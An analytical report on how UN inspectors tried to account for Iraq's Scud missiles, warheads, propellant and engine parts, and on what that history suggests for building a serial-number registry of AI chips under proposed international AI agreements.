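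The Falujah photograph is the clearest. If crews had dug up ten warheads there by 10 July, the ground should still have looked disturbed a day later. The warheads must have been somewhere else, or Iraq moved them on a different date. The Tigris Canal warheads could have spent the extra ten days in a hiding place that Iraq had not declared.

The Taji photographs are harder to interpret. They support Iraq's account up to mid-July, but also show something still buried in August. It could have been more warheads, or other equipment that Iraq had hidden there.

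In December 1998 Iraq named new storage pits for some of the special warheads, but UNSCOM could not confirm those either. Iraq had still not given the true hiding places of at least half of the special warheads. For one group of 15 biological warheads, UNSCOM had physical evidence as well as photographs. Foreign experts judged that the remains at the destruction site did not fit Iraq's claim that it blew up all 15 at once, and UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had kept some past July.

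Inspectors therefore had a nearly complete count of the special warheads but no reliable history for many of them. The wreckage that crews dug up in 1997 and 1998 showed that Iraq had destroyed the warheads by then, but not how many were still usable in 1992 or 1995.

### The propellant

On paper, the propellant balance was perfect:

| What Iraq said happened | Main fuel (tonnes) | Oxidizer (tonnes) |
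|---|---|---|
| Used in launches and engine tests | 661 | 2,436 |
| Destroyed under supervision, July 1991 | 20 | 52 |
| Destroyed in secret, August–September 1991 | 137 | 407 |
| **Declared imports** | **818** | **2,895** |

Only the second row is based on something inspectors saw. The first row is a calculation, and Iraq had no documents for the imports or the secret destruction. A crew blowing up tanks of liquid in the desert probably didn't know the contents to the nearest tonne, so the figures for the secret destruction may be what was left after someone subtracted the other two rows from the imports.

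Iraq also changed its story about the propellant tanks at the destruction site. In 1991 and 1992 it said they had been empty. When UNSCOM began to ask about the balance, Iraq said nearly half had been full, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. An explosion scatters or burns liquid, so inspectors could not dig up the remains and measure them.

Iraq appears to have held back a larger share of its propellant than of its missiles. It had imported about one tonne of fuel per missile but handed over only 20 tonnes for the 48 missiles it declared in 1991. It kept 64 per cent of its remaining missiles and, by its own later figures, 87 per cent of its remaining fuel and 89 per cent of its oxidizer. In July 1991 inspectors could have taken the small amount of fuel as a hint that Iraq had more.

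Other activities made the balance less certain. Iraq said that in 1990 it had collected more than 150 tonnes of oxidizer left in storage tanks after crews fuelled missiles, and had tried to refurbish it for reuse. It said it had destroyed this oxidizer along with the other propellants. The 407 tonnes in the table may include it, in which case it makes up more than a third of that figure; otherwise the balance omits it. Iraq had also bought some 410 tonnes of chemicals to mix its own main fuel, about half the weight of the fuel it had imported ready-made, and said it had disposed of these too.

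UNSCOM knew of two Iraqi inventory diaries covering the period of the secret destruction and repeatedly asked for them. By April 1998, UNSCOM had made no substantive progress on propellant for six months, according to its *Report of the Executive Chairman on the activities of the Special Commission* (1998). When UNMOVIC asked for the diaries again in January 2003, Iraq still said it did not have them.

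Iraq also argued, in June 1998, that any leftover propellant would be useless because the fuel lasted only seven years in storage and the oxidizer ten. UNMOVIC looked into this and judged that the propellants would still be usable, which left open a question that counting could not settle.

### The engine parts

In early 1988 Iraq told its factories to plan to make 1,000 missiles, and in early 1990 it set a first goal of 200. It maintained that it had not produced an operational one by January 1991. To test this claim, UNSCOM concentrated on two engine parts, the turbopump and the assembly that joins the combustion chamber to the nozzle.

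Iraq said it had made about 80 assemblies, of which it had used 12 in ground tests and four in flights, accepted another seven to ten for complete engines, and rejected 54 to 57. It said the number of rejects was an estimate based on expected production and not necessarily factual. Rejects made up about two thirds of the total, so the whole balance depended on that estimate. Iraq said it had melted nearly all the assemblies, but the metal blocks it showed inspectors did not contain the traces they expected.

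The turbopumps should have been easier, because UNSCOM got the numbers ordered and delivered directly from the foreign supplier. Documents showed that Iraq had received 35. Iraq accounted for them as follows:

| What Iraq said happened | Pumps | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Used in flight tests, 1990 | 4 | Documents on the flights, which do not say where the pumps came from |
| Used in ground tests, 1989–1991 | 10 | None, and delivery papers contradict some of the dates |
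| Blown up in July 1991, then dug up and melted in 1992 | 9 | An inventory that lists eight |
| Melted in July 1991 | 11 | None |
| Kept by the manufacturer after a test | 1 | Documents showing that Iraq received it |
| **Total** | **35** | |

Inspectors found evidence of only three pumps in the melted metal, and they could not tell where those had come from without laboratory analysis. A reliable figure from the supplier was therefore not enough to account for the turbopumps, which Iraq said it had melted. For the imported missiles, UNSCOM also had engines with legible numbers to check against the supplier's list.

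The supply of turbopumps limited how many engines Iraq could have hidden. If Iraq could not make turbopumps, as it claimed, it could have built at most 35 engines from the imported ones. Subtracting the four used in flights leaves 31, or 21 if Iraq really used ten more in ground tests. Iraq could have built more if it had taken pumps from Soviet engines before destroying them.

### The seven "training" missiles

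The seven Iraqi-made missiles on Iraq's 1995 inventory could have mattered more than the two missing imported ones, because there were more of them and the army already had them. UNSCOM's commissioners made the seven a priority in November 1997.

Iraq said the seven were training missiles, or perhaps only engines, which it had given to a missile unit. UNMOVIC reports that Iraq dated their production to April 1990. Iraq had no documents to confirm that they were for training. UNSCOM found no remnants of them, and had only Iraq's word that it had secretly removed the pieces in 1992.

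A training missile is plausible, because soldiers need something to practise loading and lifting, and a factory with more than 50 rejected engine assemblies could have supplied engines that did not have to work. But Iraq's balance of the 80 assemblies does not list seven that it gave to the army and then blew up. Iraq said it had melted practically all of the 80, including the unused ones between August and October 1991. Either those figures include the seven without listing them separately, or the seven were additional to the 80.

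The timing also made UNSCOM suspicious. Iraq set up a new missile brigade, Unit 223, in April 1990, the same month in which it said it had made the seven engines. In a document from that month, Iraq instructed several organisations to provide for the brigade's missiles and launchers. UNSCOM asked for records of what the brigade had received. When it asked again in November 1998, Iraq handed over some 64 pages on staff, radios and cars, with nothing about missiles.

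Laboratory analysis of fragments from the home-made engines might have shown how well Iraq had made the engines, and so whether they could have powered a real missile. Iraq said it had found some fragments in August 1997, but it refused to give them to UNSCOM, which wanted to analyse them abroad. It offered them to UNMOVIC in February 2003, a few weeks before the inspections ended.

### From counting parts to weighing scrap

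Iraq said it had destroyed most of its undamaged engine parts, nine truckloads in all, with explosives at Al Alam, near Tikrit. In September 1997 inspectors dug up the site and removed everything they found, which fit in one 12-ton truck. According to UNSCOM, these remains could account for only 10 to 15 per cent of the major engine components that Iraq said it had destroyed there.

The inspectors told Iraq about the gap. On 24 September, after the team had left, Iraq declared for the first time that it had secretly dug up Al Alam in April and May 1992 and melted most of the parts in foundries. The inspectors then looked for the melted metal and found too little of that as well. Iraq replied that it had thrown the missing items into rivers. In July 1998 an inspection team searched the rivers and recovered 300 to 400 kilograms.

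Each new explanation put the missing parts in a form or place that was harder to check. A government inventing excuses would do this, but so would one that had tried hard to destroy the evidence in 1992 and was admitting it a little at a time. The few hundred kilograms from the rivers support at least part of Iraq's story.

Since the inspectors could no longer count the parts, they tried to weigh them. UNSCOM estimated from Iraqi information that the engine parts and production tools had weighed about 108 tonnes:

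| How Iraq said it destroyed them | Declared (tonnes) | Recovered or shown to inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Explosives at Al Alam | 35 | 13.2 tonnes |
| Melting | 77, including 15 first blown up at Al Alam | 91 ingots weighing 89 tonnes |
| Dumping in rivers | 2 | 0.3–0.4 tonnes |
| Explosives at Nibai | 1 | Small quantities |
| Cutting | 8 | Damaged remnants |

The recovered metal weighs almost as much as the total, but this is less of a success than it looks. Iraq presented 12 tonnes more in ingots than it said it had melted. The foundries had been melting other material at the same time, so some of the ingots, or some of the metal in them, probably had nothing to do with missiles. Only 24 of the 91 ingots contained evidence of engine parts.

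The declared weights had also fallen. An earlier UNSCOM briefing, published by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, put the material destroyed at Al Alam at 100 tonnes and the melted material at 200, of which inspectors could verify 50. The 1999 accounting lowered these estimates to 35 and 77 tonnes. The later figures may well be more accurate, but UNSCOM based them on information that Iraq supplied after learning how much the inspectors had failed to find.

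Even from an accurate total weight, UNSCOM would have learned little about the most important parts. Production tools and dies are heavy, and a tonne of them counted the same as a tonne of turbopumps. Iraq could have kept several pumps and made up the weight with other scrap. UNSCOM acknowledged that the method mixed important items with unimportant ones, and that in most cases it had only Iraq's word that a piece of metal came from the missile programme.

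### Judging what Iraq could build

When weighing also failed, UNSCOM tried to work out how many engines Iraq could have produced. The factory machines were a good place to start because many still existed. Iraq had insisted for years that the main purpose of its engine project was to develop welding and other techniques for making agricultural pumps. UNSCOM identified over a hundred of the project's machines and other major pieces of equipment. It had five machines destroyed in July 1995, tagged eleven that Iraq could no longer use for missiles, and released the rest for civilian work.

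Inspectors could return to a tagged machine and check whether it was still there. These checks could not show what the machine had produced before 1991, but they made new production harder to hide.

To judge past production, UNSCOM relied on foreign experts it consulted in July 1998. They thought Iraq could assemble a few engines by the end of 1990 but still had production problems. UNMOVIC later noted that in 1998 Iraq was having trouble with the engine of the Al Samoud, a smaller missile based on the same technology. This gives some support to Iraq's claim that it never made a combat-ready Scud engine. UNMOVIC still thought Iraq could have built a small number from imported turbopumps and its own parts.

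Such a judgement can show that a large hidden force is unlikely, but not whether Iraq had seven engines or none. It also goes out of date. The experts' finding that Iraq could not make gyroscopes applied only up to the end of 1990. According to UNSCOM, Iraq went on receiving gyroscope parts from abroad until November 1991, and in 1993 it assigned a factory to work on them again. Iraq said these efforts had been very short, but it had no documents to support this.

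## What inspectors and governments concluded from the remaining gaps

### The verdict of November 1997

UNSCOM's commissioners met in New York on 21 November 1997 to decide what to tell the Security Council about the remaining gaps. They were diplomats and technical experts who advised the chairman, and several had also worked as inspectors in Iraq.

They met during a crisis. Three weeks earlier, Iraq had announced in Hamdoon and Aziz's *Letter dated 29 October 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1997) that it was barring Americans from taking part in inspections. UNSCOM's staff had withdrawn to Bahrain and returned to Iraq only on the day of the meeting.

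Richard Butler forwarded the commissioners' report to the Council in his *Letter dated 22 November 1997 from the Executive Chairman* (1997). The commissioners were satisfied that 817 of the 819 imported missiles were "effectively accounted for", and they did not ask Iraq to explain the other two. They gave priority to the warheads, the major missile parts and Iraq's own missile production, including the seven "training" missiles, and did not mention propellant.

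The commissioners were more hopeful about the nuclear file. They understood that the International Atomic Energy Agency would have grounds for an early favourable report if Iraq supplied a few clarifications and cooperated over the use of aircraft. On missiles, they said only that early progress could help the move towards long-term monitoring. The Council endorsed their conclusions on 3 December, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. It thus accepted the count of imported missiles but kept the missile file open.

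UNSCOM's inspectors had given the Council a similar assessment two days before the meeting. According to the United Nations' *In progress at UNHQ* (1997), one of them, Fouad El Khatib, then told reporters that UNSCOM could not verify the current state of Iraq's own missile programme but knew that it was active. An active programme was not in itself a violation, because Iraq was still allowed to develop missiles with ranges of up to 150 kilometres.

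### Iraq's case for closing the file

In the October letter, Tariq Aziz wrote that Iraq no longer had any banned weapons. He asked the Council to apply paragraph 22 of its ceasefire resolution, which would end the ban on Iraqi exports. He accused UNSCOM of dragging out its work on behalf of the United States, which he said would keep the embargo in place whether or not Iraq complied. He offered to let committees from other Council members visit any site they wished.

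Iraq's government answered UNSCOM's briefing point by point in its *Lettre datée du 24 novembre 1997* (1997). It wrote that it had managed to make only about a quarter of an engine's components, and had been unable to make or import two others, a stabiliser and a regulator. It had therefore used Russian-made ones in its four test flights with home-made engines, three of which had failed.

If this was true, Iraq could not build a working engine without taking parts from a Soviet one. According to the letter, UNSCOM said it had evidence that Iraq had removed vital parts from some missiles before destroying them and used the parts in others. Iraq replied that American, French and Russian laboratories had examined the wrecked engines and found no proof of this. UNSCOM did not list salvaged parts among its priority issues in January 1999, which gives Iraq's reply some support. But a laboratory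 may not be able to tell whether a small part was missing before an explosion or lost in it.

Iraq argued that the other gaps were minor because UNSCOM had treated the engine as the most important part until 1995. Joint digging had already turned up nose cones from 195 of the 258 warheads that Iraq said it had left after the Gulf War. Iraq also said that UNSCOM had agreed in July 1997 to treat propellant as a secondary matter that could wait for long-term monitoring. The commissioners' list of priorities is consistent with that claim.

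According to the letter, inspectors had seen the propellant tanks in August and September 1991 and had asked Iraq to destroy them with flamethrowers. A later team could count the tanks but not measure their contents, because the liquid was too dangerous to approach. This account would explain why nobody knew the quantities, but it does not fit well with Iraq's statements in 1991 and 1992 that the tanks at the destruction site were empty.

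Iraq weakened its case by claiming that UNSCOM had found nothing since 1991 that Iraq had not declared. UNSCOM had shown just that summer that Iraq had given a false date for destroying its launchers.

### Why UNSCOM kept the file open

In June 1998 UNSCOM gave the Council a list of the tasks Iraq had to complete before UNSCOM could report that Iraq had disarmed. According to UNSCOM, Iraq rejected the list and refused to discuss propellant. In January 1999 UNSCOM's priority issues for missiles were the warheads, the propellant, the seven Iraqi-made missiles and the major parts for making more, and did not include the two missing imported missiles.

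UNSCOM reasoned that if Iraq had kept Scud propellant or warheads, it had probably kept missiles too. Iraq had apparently held biological warheads past July 1991, which added to this suspicion. The seven Iraqi-made missiles were a more direct concern because they might have been operational weapons.

The argument from equipment holds only if Iraq still had propellant or warheads. UNSCOM had found only that Iraq could not prove it had destroyed them all, not that it still had any. Anyone who overlooked that condition could mistake a missing document for evidence of a hidden missile.

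UNSCOM warned that if Iraq could not settle the priority issues, this would point to "more ominous explanations" for the other gaps. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the British investigation into the 2003 war, UNSCOM had deduced that Iraq's leaders decided in 1991 to give up only part of their stocks, mainly the least modern weapons, and to keep the means to revive production.

In August 1998 Iraq declared that UNSCOM must either show that Iraq still had banned items or certify that it had disarmed. UNSCOM objected that this would reverse the system the Council had set up and would probably lead to serious errors, because Iraq controlled access to the most basic information. Iraq's rule would have rewarded a state for hiding its weapons well, but under UNSCOM's rule, a state that had destroyed both its weapons and the evidence might never satisfy the inspectors.

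Iraq concluded that it would "always be under siege regardless of what it does", as quoted by the Iraq Inquiry. Butler wrote in the letter accompanying his *Report by the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* that he still believed UNSCOM could finish quickly if Iraq disclosed everything.

### Estimates of a hidden force

Several governments and officials estimated how many missiles Iraq had kept. The US Department of Defense collected some of the figures in its study of the Gulf War Scud attacks. The British government gave its view in a written answer to Parliament on 3 February 1999, recorded in Hansard (1999). Britain and the United States published new estimates in the autumn of 2002, as they made the case for confronting Iraq.

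| Date | Who gave the estimate | Missiles Iraq might have kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Robert Gates, Director of Central Intelligence | "Perhaps hundreds" |
| After 1992 | James Woolsey, his successor | 100–200 |
| Undated | Israeli sources | Up to 100 |
| 1996 | Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's chairman | 6–16 |
| Mid-1996 | An Iraqi general who had defected | About 40 |
| 1998 | US government white paper | A small force |
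| February 1999 | British government | Possibly a small number |
| September 2002 | British government dossier | Up to 20 |
| October 2002 | US National Intelligence Estimate | Up to a few dozen |

The engine count was the strongest evidence against the estimates that Iraq had kept 100 or more missiles. Before UNSCOM identified the engines, all 85 of the missiles that Iraq said it had secretly destroyed could have survived. Iraq could then have kept 100 imported missiles by falsifying the fate of only 15 of the 686 that it said it had disposed of before the ceasefire. Once UNSCOM had identified 83 of the engines, Iraq would have had to falsify the fate of 98 of the 686, or one in seven, to keep 100 missiles, and of 198 to keep 200. UNSCOM had found no falsification on that scale in its documents or from outside sources.

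The range of 6 to 16 predates the excavations of November 1996, so the engines cannot be the reason it was so much lower. UNSCOM had probably narrowed the range by studying Iraq's records of launches and tests.

The later estimates were consistent with the engine count because they did not require Iraq to have kept many intact imported missiles. In the 1998 white paper, the US government suggested that Iraq might have combined hidden guidance systems with Iraqi-made parts. George Robertson, the British defence secretary, acknowledged in the 1999 answer that UNSCOM believed it had accounted for all but two of the Soviet missiles. He still thought Iraq might have concealed a few, because it had made components itself and because UNSCOM could not be certain that all the missiles had been complete when Iraq destroyed them.

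The 2002 figures were higher, although UNSCOM had dug up no new wreckage since leaving Iraq in December 1998. The US agencies based theirs on gaps in Iraq's accounting to UNSCOM. If the count of imports was right, only two imported missiles were missing, so a force of 20 would have needed at least 18 missiles with Iraqi-made engines. A few dozen would have been close to the theoretical maximum of 33, which is the two missing missiles plus one for each of the 31 imported turbopumps Iraq had, at most, after its test flights. To reach 33, Iraq would have had to build a working engine from every pump, and the foreign experts UNSCOM consulted thought it could assemble only a few.

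The Department of Defense presented early and late estimates in one list and said that many of them indicated a substantial stock. But the list included estimates that Gates and Woolsey had made years before UNSCOM identified the engines, as well as the doubtful figure of 80 home-made missiles. The department itself concluded only that Iraq probably still had some Scud-type missiles and might be able to produce more.

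### UNMOVIC's assessment of March 2003

UNMOVIC reviewed the evidence and identified about 100 unresolved issues across all the weapons programmes, which it grouped into 29 clusters. It explained that most were unresolved because convincing evidence was lacking. The evidence contradicted Iraq's account in only a few cases.

UNMOVIC concluded that it could not rule out that Iraq had kept some Scud-type missiles. It doubted Iraq's account of the 14 target missiles, and it thought Iraq might have kept the missing warheads and propellant for a banned missile force. It was also concerned about Iraq's work on Scud guidance in 1993 and about the launcher parts a middleman had offered Iraq in 1995, possibly enough for one or two launchers.

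UNMOVIC gave no estimate of how many missiles Iraq might have kept. "Cannot be excluded" describes the limits of the evidence, and an inspector could say it about something very unlikely. The governments' phrase "up to 20" could also include zero, but readers are more likely to remember the 20.

UNMOVIC also listed what Iraq could do to resolve the doubts. It first suggested that Iraq hand over any remaining missiles, which Iraq could not do if it had none. Most of its other suggestions were to produce documents and metal fragments, many of which Iraq said it had destroyed. UNMOVIC recognised that some issues might never have a satisfactory answer, and hoped stricter monitoring could make up for this.

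### From "unaccounted for" to "retained"

A gap in the evidence suggests that Iraq kept an item only if destroying it would probably have left proof. Inspectors could expect to find the remains of a buried engine, so a missing engine was a reason for some suspicion. Propellant would have left the same gap whether Iraq had burnt it or hidden it.

Probability theory gives a rule for how much a gap should change an analyst's mind:

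**new odds = old odds × (chance of the gap if Iraq kept the items ÷ chance of the gap if Iraq destroyed them)**

Suppose an analyst starts with odds of 1 to 10 that Iraq has a hidden force. She thinks the propellant records are certain to have a gap if the force exists, and have a one in five chance of a gap if it does not. Finding a gap therefore multiplies the odds by five, to 1 to 2, which is a probability of 33 per cent. If she treats the gaps in the warheads and the engine parts as independent evidence of the same strength, she multiplies by five twice more and reaches odds of 12.5 to 1, a probability of 93 per cent.

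These numbers are invented, but they show why several gaps can look much more convincing than one when an analyst wrongly treats them as independent. Iraq said it had destroyed the warheads, propellant and engine parts in the same months, in secret and mostly without records. If that was true, one cause explained all three gaps, and after allowing for the first, the analyst should hardly have been surprised by the others. Her estimate should have stayed much closer to 33 per cent. If she had known from the start that Iraq kept few records of the destruction, even the first gap should have changed her estimate very little.

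UNSCOM still had good reason to consider the gaps together. A usable force needs missiles, warheads, propellant and launchers, so if inspectors had fully accounted for any one of these, they could have ruled the force out. They could not do so because gaps remained in several of them.

But the scarcest part would have limited the size of the force. UNSCOM could not account for about 50 warheads and enough propellant for roughly a hundred missiles, but it had accounted for all but two of the imported engines. Iraq could have used the rest of the warheads and propellant only with engines it had made itself or with imported missiles it had falsely recorded as used.

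The number of past launches was also uncertain. Iraq declared that it had fired 93 Scuds in the Gulf War. The Department of Defense counted about 88 and thought several more had probably failed soon after launch. An unedited list released to veterans had entries for about 344 missiles, mainly because it included several reports of the same attacks.

Aerial photographs and wreckage were stronger evidence of concealment than the gaps. They contradicted Iraq's account of when it had destroyed its launchers and some of its special warheads. This showed that Iraq had kept weapons for longer than it admitted in 1991, but it is poor evidence that Iraq still had them in 2003.

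### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group could search the country without the government's permission. It found no evidence that Iraq had kept Scud-type missiles after 1991, and judged that most of the credible evidence suggested Iraq had not.

The group gave three reasons for this. Former officials, including the commander of the missile force, told it that Iraq had destroyed the last missiles in 1991. Its teams visited places where informants said Iraq had hidden missiles, and found none. It also recovered the Iraqi list with the serial numbers of all 819 imported missiles. Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, the former head of military industries, suspected otherwise. He suggested that a restricted area near Khanaqin would have been an ideal hiding place, but he had no evidence that Iraq had used it.

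None of these grounds is conclusive. The officials might have had reasons to lie, the list came from Iraq, and searchers can overlook a missile. But the grounds support each other better than the earlier gaps did, because a search of a suspected hiding place does not depend on whether Iraq kept good records in 1991.

The group reached its conclusion without finding records that accounted for the last two missiles. UNSCOM had been left with the same gap, but the group also had the results of a search for the missiles themselves. Iraq's conduct in the war supports the same conclusion. It fired about five Al Samud II missiles and 12 to 16 of another short-range type, the Al Fat'h, at coalition forces, but no Al Husseins. A government facing overthrow would have had little reason to save its longest-range missiles.

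The group had much larger gaps in its accounts of these newer missiles. According to UNMOVIC, the group reported that up to 36 Al Samud IIs and 34 Al Fat'hs were unaccounted for, based partly on unconfirmed interviews. Iraq had built these missiles only a few years earlier, and the group had access to the factories and many of the people involved. Given those gaps, two unmatched Scuds out of 819, some of them nearly thirty years old, look less suspicious.

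The group also offered an explanation for why Iraq had been so evasive if it had no missiles to hide. Iraq feared Iran's growing military strength and did not want inspections to expose its own weakness. The group also found plans or designs for three ballistic missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres, none of which had reached production. The suspicion that Iraq still wanted long-range missiles was therefore better founded than the suspicion that it had kept some.

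### UNMOVIC's lessons about secret destruction

UNMOVIC concluded in *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a chapter of its history of the inspections, that Iraq had in essence made a full accounting impossible by destroying weapons and documents on its own. Iraq's false statements in the early years made matters worse. Inspectors began to investigate like detectives rather than simply check declarations, and it became almost impossible for Iraq to convince them that it had nothing more to disclose.

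After 1995, the inspectors increasingly expected Iraq to prove that it had no banned weapons left. UNMOVIC also acknowledged that this was very difficult for any country and in many cases impossible, and called proving a negative "a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections". South Africa and Libya had an easier time because they admitted their past programmes and invited inspectors to check them. Other governments accepted their declarations.

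A second paper, UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work*, describes the same problem with the nerve agent VX. Iraq destroyed its stocks in secret, which prolonged the investigation and eliminated physical evidence that inspectors needed to establish how much VX it had made. UNMOVIC thought nobody could know whether an earlier, voluntary disclosure would have fully resolved the matter.

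In the same paper UNMOVIC said that Iraq had been unable to make liquid-propellant missile engines itself. If this applied to Scud engines, the seven Iraqi-made missiles were probably never usable weapons. But in March 2003 UNMOVIC had thought that Iraq could have built a few such engines from its own parts and imported turbopumps. The later statement may mean only that Iraq could not make a whole engine without imports.

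UNMOVIC's main lesson about destruction was that an inspected country must not destroy evidence unless inspectors are there to supervise and register the destruction. Iraq had followed this procedure once, with the 48 missiles it declared in 1991, so UNSCOM never had to dig in the desert to find out whether those missiles had existed.

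## Building a starting list of AI chips by serial number

The Soviet delivery list gave UNSCOM a starting total that did not depend on Iraq's own declarations. Nobody has published a comparable list of AI chips, but several proposals for international agreements on AI require someone to compile one.

### Why governments might count AI chips

Developers train the most capable AI models on thousands of specialised chips at once. They also need data and algorithms, but anyone who has those can copy them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects. It judges that governments could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but might be able to after five years of serious work.

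If governments agreed to limit AI training, each would want to be sure that the others had no secret stock of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives inspectors two tasks. They would have to check that declared chips were doing what their owners said, and that nobody had a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips. UNSCOM faced something like the second task when it looked for undeclared Scuds.

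Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent the development of AI much smarter than humans (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

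The limit of 16 makes sense because so few chips would take a long time to reach the banned total. An H100 performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 16 would take almost five years, while a thousand would take about a month.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. The United States has a more immediate reason to track chips, because it requires a licence to ship Nvidia's advanced chips to Chinese customers and wants to know whether any reach them without one.

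### What the proposals would require

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit described a way to verify rules on AI training that relied partly on accounts of who held which chips. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, worked out how inspectors might check such accounts. Under Baker's hypothetical treaty, each state would have to tell an international organisation the location, specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip on its territory, and declare the machines that make the chips.

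Later proposals add a history for each chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls for a central database in which manufacturers would register every high-performance chip. It would record each chip's serial number, declared use, and transfers between organisations or countries. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) discusses a registry to which owners would report possession, transfer and decommissioning. Such a registry would be a material balance that owners kept up to date, whereas UNSCOM had to reconstruct one for Iraq's Scuds years later.

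The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a 120-day deadline for registering chips and asks for 14 days' notice of transfers. To find chips already sold, the coalition would use chip and server makers' sales records, along with intelligence, whistleblowers, inspections and data on electricity consumption, so it would not depend entirely on owners' declarations.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a chip registry to the accounts that countries keep of nuclear material, and rates the registry as feasible in the near term. Nuclear arms control is the usual precedent in this literature. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), for example, cites the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026 and had allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections a year to count each other's weapons. Baker discusses Iraq as a country that nearly developed nuclear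 weapons despite inspections.

This report's comparison of AI chips with Iraq's Scuds does not come from any of these proposals. New START inspectors checked weapons that both governments had agreed to declare, while UNSCOM dealt with a government that had hidden some of its weapons. The comparison is useful because a chip agreement would have to work in both situations.

### Who could play the supplier's part

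Iraq's Scuds apparently came from one seller, but an AI chip passes through several companies before anyone uses it. A designer such as Nvidia sends its plans to a foundry, which makes the pieces of silicon called dies. A packager joins the dies to memory, and an assembler mounts the resulting package on a circuit board to make a module. A server maker builds the modules into computers for a data centre.

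| Company | What its records could show | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | The identifier of each finished chip and its first buyer | Later owners |
| Foundry | How many dies it made for each customer | Where the finished chips went |
| Packager | How many working packages it made from the dies | The final buyers |
| Server maker | Which modules went into each server, and who bought it | Resales and removed modules |
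| Data centre | Which chips are on site and who rents them | Anyone to whom the renter gives access |

According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), reports from six of these companies would be enough to start a registry: Nvidia, the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The last four buy chips in bulk and also design their own. The list leaves out AMD, one of Nvidia's competitors, but TSMC makes AMD's AI chips, so TSMC's records should include them.

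The companies' records overlap, so inspectors could check them against each other. Suppose a foundry made enough dies for a million chips and the designer reported selling 950,000. The other 50,000 might have failed their tests, or they might be in a warehouse or in a shipment that the designer did not report. Inspectors would at least know to ask about them. UNSCOM could not check the Soviet list this way and relied on its match with the wreckage.

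A foundry's records can still be misleading. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, repeats an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. If so, TSMC presumably recorded the right number of chips but under the wrong customers' names, and a count of China's chips based on those records would have been too low by more than two million.

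How independent a chip maker's records are also depends on which country is being inspected. Nvidia's records would be as independent of China as the Soviet records were of Iraq. But Nvidia is an American company, so in an inspection of the United States its records would be much closer to a declaration by the inspected country. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) expects that a census of existing chips would use makers' records, but warns that governments might get companies under their jurisdiction to falsify them. TSMC's records would be an outside check on both countries, although China might not regard a Taiwanese company as neutral.

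Old sales records would probably be the most trustworthy, because the companies wrote them before there was any agreement to evade. The buyers' names in them would be less reliable, because the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since 2022 and smugglers already have a reason to lie about who is buying.

### Which number identifies a chip

UNSCOM counted engines because each missile had one and the engine's serial number survived. A registry of AI chips would also need a part that identifies each chip, and there are several candidates.

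The server's serial number is the easiest to read and the least useful, because anyone with a screwdriver can move the modules to another server. The number printed on the module is better, and Nvidia's monitoring software can report it without anybody opening the machine. The software can also report a second identifier, for the processor, that is not on any label. This identifier is useful because a printed label can come off and a workshop could move the processor to a different board. Iraq's warhead records went wrong in a similar way when soldiers copied serial numbers from containers that held other warheads.

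An identifier inside the silicon would stay with the processor through all of this. But companies would have to agree on what counts as one chip. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators have two dies in each package. If a foundry reported dies and Nvidia reported packages, half the chips would seem to be missing even if none were hidden.

A serial number is also easy to copy onto a substitute, which is one reason UNSCOM sent the engines to laboratories. Newer AI chips are harder to fake because they can prove their identity cryptographically, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes. The chip contains a secret key that never leaves it. An inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip uses the key to compute a reply, and the inspector checks the reply against the chip's public key. Someone who had copied only the serial number could not produce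 the right reply.

For working chips, this is much stronger evidence than UNSCOM had, though a broken chip may not reply at all. The evidence still depends on the manufacturer installing a different key in every chip and keeping no copies. Baker and colleagues warn that features built into chips pose severe security problems, partly because governments may not trust the supplier, and that owners might have to replace insecure chips.

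### Millions of chips instead of 819

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* puts production at millions of AI chips a year. Even one million is more than 1,200 times the number of Scuds Iraq imported in 14 years.

If a count of a million chips were as complete as UNSCOM's, which left two of 819 missiles unaccounted for, about 2,400 chips would be unaccounted for. That is enough for 150 groups of the largest size that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites. If all 2,400 chips were as fast as H100s, someone who brought them together could finish a banned training run in about 12 days.

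An error that was tolerable for missiles could therefore be too large for chips. Two Scuds would have added little to Iraq's military power, but missing chips are more dangerous in large numbers, and their owner can use them repeatedly. A registry of several million chips would have to be much more accurate than UNSCOM's count, or inspectors would need other ways to detect a secret data centre, such as monitoring electricity use.

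The large number of chips is less of a problem for the paperwork. A computer can compare millions of serial numbers in seconds, whereas experts could spend months on one wrong digit on a missile part. Inspectors would not have to read every number in a data centre either. If 1 per cent of the chips listed for a site were missing, a check of 300 entries chosen at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. This check could not reveal chips that nobody had registered.

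A missing number would reveal more in a worldwide registry of chips than it did in the list of Iraq's missiles. If chip makers registered everything they made for every customer, including chips that failed in the factory, the registry would account for every number, and a particular company could be asked to explain any gap.

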